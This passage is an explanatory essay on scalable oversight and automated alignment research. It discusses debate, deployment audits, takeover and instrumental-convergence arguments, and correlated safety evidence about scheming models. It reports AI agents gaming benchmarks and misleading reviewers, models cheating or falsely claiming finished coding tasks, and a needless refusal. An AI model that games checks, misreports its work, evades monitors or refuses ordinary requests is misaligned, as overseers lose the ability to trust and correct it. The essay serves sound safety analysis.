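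The model with b and m shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose a developer replaces four steps with eight smaller ones, and this cuts the new error in each step from 2 to 1 percent. The final error rate falls from 3.8 to 2.0 percent if m is 0.5, but rises from 10.7 to 16.5 percent if m is 1.2.

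## Is better grading enough for systems more capable than people?

Suppose the cycle works, so that mistakes stay small from round to round and evaluators accurately grade even work they couldn't have judged alone. An accurate grade is the one a person would give after fully understanding the work. Developers would still need to know whether a model trained on these grades has the aims people intended, and whether they could trust it with research that nobody yet knows how to do.

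### What accurate grades would achieve

When evaluators miss a flaw, a model that hides it scores as well as one that avoids it. If grades were accurate, a model that tried to deceive its evaluators would score worse than one that did the work properly, so training would discourage deception.

OpenAI's 2022 plan builds on this cycle. OpenAI thought it would be very difficult to find a method that works at every level of capability, so it aimed to align one system well enough to do alignment research faster and better than people can. Assisted grading would then only have to work on research at roughly human level.

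Even within training, accurate grades aren't enough on their own. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) lists what debate would need to solve "outer alignment", which means that the behavior earning the most reward is the behavior people want. Besides good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments, debate would need guarantees that the model explores enough different behaviors to find the best one. For example, training can't reward a model for admitting that it failed if the model never tries doing so.

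OpenAI conceded that the hardest parts of alignment might have little to do with the training signal. It argued that developers would need a good signal anyway, which seems right.

### Behavior that nobody grades

If two models behave the same way in every situation where evaluators grade them, they get the same grades, and evaluators can't tell them apart by grading more accurately. One may do good work because it has the aims people intended, and the other because good work earns good grades. The two may act very differently in situations that evaluators don't grade.

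Irving, now chief scientist of the alignment research organization Resolution, gave a mild example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Around 2022, DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its answers but wrote extremely racist poems. Better grading of its factual answers would not have prevented this.

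The interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that more capable models would generalize better. Irving thought this might be true but didn't want to depend on it. He had recently asked Claude Fable about his rental contract, and it refused because it mistook the question for something like a cyberattack. Anecdotes like this are about clumsy generalization, not hidden aims, and developers can fix such problems once they notice them. They would find it much harder to notice a model that behaves well only when it expects to be graded.

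One reply is to grade the model's work during deployment. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the change from training to deployment than about other problems, partly because developers can continue training on deployment data. If evaluators grade a random 1 percent of a model's actions, and the model can't tell which ones, any misbehavior risks being caught. But on average the model would still get away with 99 bad actions before evaluators caught one. That may be acceptable for sloppy code, but not if a single action could do irreversible harm, such as helping a dangerous model escape its developer's control.

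Reed also recalled an argument by Rohin Shah, who led the Google DeepMind work on amplified oversight described earlier. Shah argued that models won't learn to take over the world because developers will mostly train them on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month, which is too short for a takeover to be a useful strategy. Irving called this "a completely wrong argument" because a plan that takes years might consist of tasks that each take less than a week, such as writing an outline and carrying out each of its many steps.

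Irving's reply shows that a model trained on short tasks might be able to carry out a long plan, but not that it would try to. To explain why it might try, he relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power and self-preservation help with almost any goal. Developers already train models to set useful intermediate goals and recover from mistakes, and Irving sees no natural point where those skills would stop short of gathering power. His argument makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how likely it is.

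### Grades for work with no agreed standard

When experts would disagree even with unlimited time, there is no single accurate grade, and developers have to decide whose judgment to train on. In its plan, OpenAI explicitly set aside the question of whom AI systems should be aligned to.

People can judge some tasks well without a written standard. For example, they can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to define exactly what a bus looks like. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about the fuzzy tasks that people consistently misjudge.

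Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, offers a more hopeful comparison. Scalable oversight tries to reward models for finding truths that nobody knows or can check in advance, and people have found such truths for centuries. He describes four ways people do this and matches each to a way of training models.

| How people make progress | Equivalent in training | Hubinger's view |
|---|---|---|
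| Experiments and practical results | Reward outcomes that can be checked | Very important, but not the only way |
| Peer review | Reward what a grader or a debate judge approves | Mostly skeptical, except where checking is easy |
| Honest researchers work on a problem for a long time and share what they find | Let a model think for a long time, then train it on the result | Produces much of human progress |
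| Markets reward people for good predictions | Reward accurate forecasts, and ideas that would change them | Promising and underexplored |

The cycle is closest to peer review, which Hubinger trusts least. In several scientific fields, researchers learned to produce results that impressed reviewers but didn't replicate. Accurate grades would prevent that by definition, so his comparison is mainly a reason to doubt that assisted review alone will produce accurate grades.

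His preferred alternatives also have difficulties. Honest researchers make progress partly because they want to find the truth, but whether a model has that goal is the question at issue. A market works because people eventually find out who was right, which may never happen with a question in philosophy.

### Errors in AI-written alignment research

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that handing alignment research to AI could lead people to deploy a dangerous model because the research wrongly convinced them it was safe. They argue that this could happen even if none of the AIs doing the research is "scheming", meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

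In the kind of program they consider, one generation of AI agents works with people to align the next generation and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their own successors. This has the same structure as the induction argument for the cycle, except that each round depends on a safety assessment as well as grades.

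Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable model is aligned, since that would mean giving it a real chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. Scientists have often misjudged what their evidence showed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Physicists were able to correct that mistake, but people who deploy a misaligned superintelligence may not get the chance to correct theirs.

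Human alignment researchers make mistakes too, so the argument depends on whether AI mistakes are harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think they will be:

1. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
2. AI agents make unfamiliar mistakes. One might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what the researchers are looking for.
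3. Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.
4. Agents produce so much research that people have to review it quickly.
5. A solution for superintelligence may rest on arguments that no person can follow.

Accurate grades would largely remove the pressure toward errors that reviewers miss, so that objection applies more to ordinary human feedback than to a cycle that works. The objection about unfamiliar mistakes is also weaker than it sounds, because people may overlook a mistake they would never make, but they may also spot it at once. In the complementarity studies, people corrected more of one AI's errors than another AI did. Shared mistakes and arguments that people can't understand seem more serious, because asking the same agents to check again helps with neither.

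Some of the evidence comes from models that newer ones have replaced. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. They acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but they worry that the same habits would be more difficult to detect in harder work.

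### Ten papers with the same assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. An example with invented numbers shows how much this shared dependence matters.

Suppose a developer starts with even odds that the model is scheming. Each paper's reassuring result is three times as likely if the model is honest as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds in favor of honesty become

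3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers would be equally reassuring about an honest model and a scheming one. The ten results are then about a tenth as likely for a scheming model as for an honest one, so the probability that the model is scheming is about

0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9%

The developer who treats the papers as independent underestimates the danger by a factor of more than 5,000. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely help.

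An assistant could point out that the papers share an assumption, and a person could easily confirm it. It is harder to judge whether the assumption has a 1, 10 or 40 percent chance of being wrong. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about scalable oversight in general. Splitting up a safety assessment leaves people with smaller judgments to make, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. This helps if the smaller judgments are easier, but the researchers consider it an open question whether they are easier in alignment research.

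They also argue that existing methods have no good way to combine the parts. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on one another. One of their suggestions is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and to score that agent by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. People would have much less to check, but if all the original research depends on one mistaken theory, the condensed version could repeat the mistake and still score well.

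### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Automated research looks much more promising when a test can replace some of this judgment. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described an experiment from an Anthropic research program. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten problems in small open models, including deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each problem, it went like this:

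1. Four other agents survey earlier research.
2. Five research agents each propose a way to train the model. A monitor rejects shortcuts such as using test data or copying a stronger model's behavior.
3. Each agent trains the model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate evaluator scores the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents see one another's scores and try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closes. A model that improves from 40 to 70 percent closes half the gap. The evaluator then takes the geometric mean across benchmarks, which heavily penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 90, 90 and 10 percent of three gaps scores only 43 percent, and one that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero.

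The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the gains went beyond learning the tests. But when the agents optimized for a single benchmark instead of several, the results did not generalize.

Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving new agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

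The comparison gives the AI an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Anthropic's summary compares Claude's 85 percent score on deception with 20 percent for people, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. According to the same summary, Claude's best method was 20 percent better than the best human one. The experiment suggests that agents can search through ideas quickly and cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 paid to each researcher, but it doesn't show that they have better research judgment.

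The scores also suggest that qualities people measure less carefully can get worse. Anthropic writes that the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities, but scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The safeguard allowed these drops because it used too few test questions to detect any smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the safeguard rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged. Since scores fell for every method, the fixes probably did weaken the models' ability to follow instructions.

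When results can be measured, a bad idea wastes only half an hour, and the agent learns that it failed from a score that doesn't depend on how well the agent argues. Without a trustworthy score, picking the best of 150 methods would mostly mean picking the one that most impresses reviewers.

People also have to know about a problem before they can build a benchmark for it. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have built one, and that others may only appear when agents work for days, which would make every attempt slow. Citing Bowkis and colleagues, they warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the measurable part of alignment research isn't the part on which safety ultimately depends, which is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that AI can do well on that part.

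Even with these measurements, some agents cheated. A monitor and a second check confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or tried to mislead the reviewer about what it was doing. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

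### An assistant that is useful before it is dangerous

OpenAI's plan relies on models helping with alignment research. It could work if models become capable enough to help before they become too dangerous to use unless they are already aligned. Otherwise, developers would have to solve alignment before they could get that help.

OpenAI gave some reasons to expect the favorable order. A model doing alignment research only needs human-level ability in a few relevant fields. Language models start with a lot of knowledge about human values and no goals of their own, and they can do this work without unrestricted internet access. In one run by Chen and colleagues, removing internet access made no detectable difference, which gives limited support to the last point.

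For measurable problems, u now seems to be below d, since agents have found useful methods without causing a disaster. It is much less clear whether u is below d for the research needed to align a superintelligence, because a system capable of that research might also be able to mislead the people reviewing its work. Today's agents aren't obviously easy to contain either, since some of OpenAI's took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

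The most direct test so far had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released model. It needed only about 2,400 training examples.

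This is impressive, but the two models were only two points apart on a general capability index. The final score also came from the same kind of automated audit that Claude Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve scores on, so the training may have done less to improve behavior the audit doesn't cover. An earlier Anthropic experiment is another reason for caution. Nine Claude agents beat a human team at getting a strong model to learn from a weak one, but The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production.

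Irving described the basic difficulty with a thought experiment. If developers already had a perfectly aligned superintelligence, it could supervise the training of all the weaker models, and this would probably go well. In reality, the weaker models come first and have to guide the stronger ones, and Irving said "we just don't know" whether that works.

### How much researchers expect from the plan

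Irving believes the leading labs all rely on some mixture of training a model's character, having models help supervise themselves, and monitoring them closely. He thinks this could work, but calls it "very dicey". He disagrees with more optimistic researchers largely about generalization. He and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were discussing this as early as 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on good behavior to keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving expects some kind of sudden change when models pass human level, and all the evidence so far comes from before that point.

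Irving also says that none of the oversight methods now in use definitely works at scale. Models can debate for only a few turns before their accuracy drops sharply, so current experiments can't show how a long debate between superintelligent systems would go. He wants researchers to study that situation with mathematical models and small experiments designed to reproduce particular obstacles. He also thinks AI development should slow down now.

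In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of attempts to build superintelligence, at the ILIAD III conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said he expected that current human institutions "or their close neighbors" would be unable to align superintelligence. Irving raised a hand to signal strong disagreement. Since Irving doesn't consider existing methods adequate either, they seem to differ mainly over whether people can develop better ones.

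Yudkowsky's wider position offers little hope for a plan based on improving today's training. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. It argues that such a system would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and it calls for aggressive policy to prevent the catastrophe.

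Hubinger is much more positive about existing models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025), he judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. These judgments are consistent if a model's good behavior on work that people can check is weak evidence of how it will behave on work that they can't.

*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a November interview with Christiano, who helped invent both RLHF and amplification. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help through the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

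A combination of approaches could have better than even odds of being enough, even if each approach alone does not. If three approaches each had a 40 percent chance of being enough and failed independently, there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one was enough. But if all three failed for the same reason, such as the model behaving well whenever it suspected a test, using them together would be no better than using one.

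Patel summarizes the remaining hope as AI systems working out a solution themselves while they rapidly improve one another. OpenAI proposed something similar in 2022, but this plan would leave people far less time to review the work. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down.
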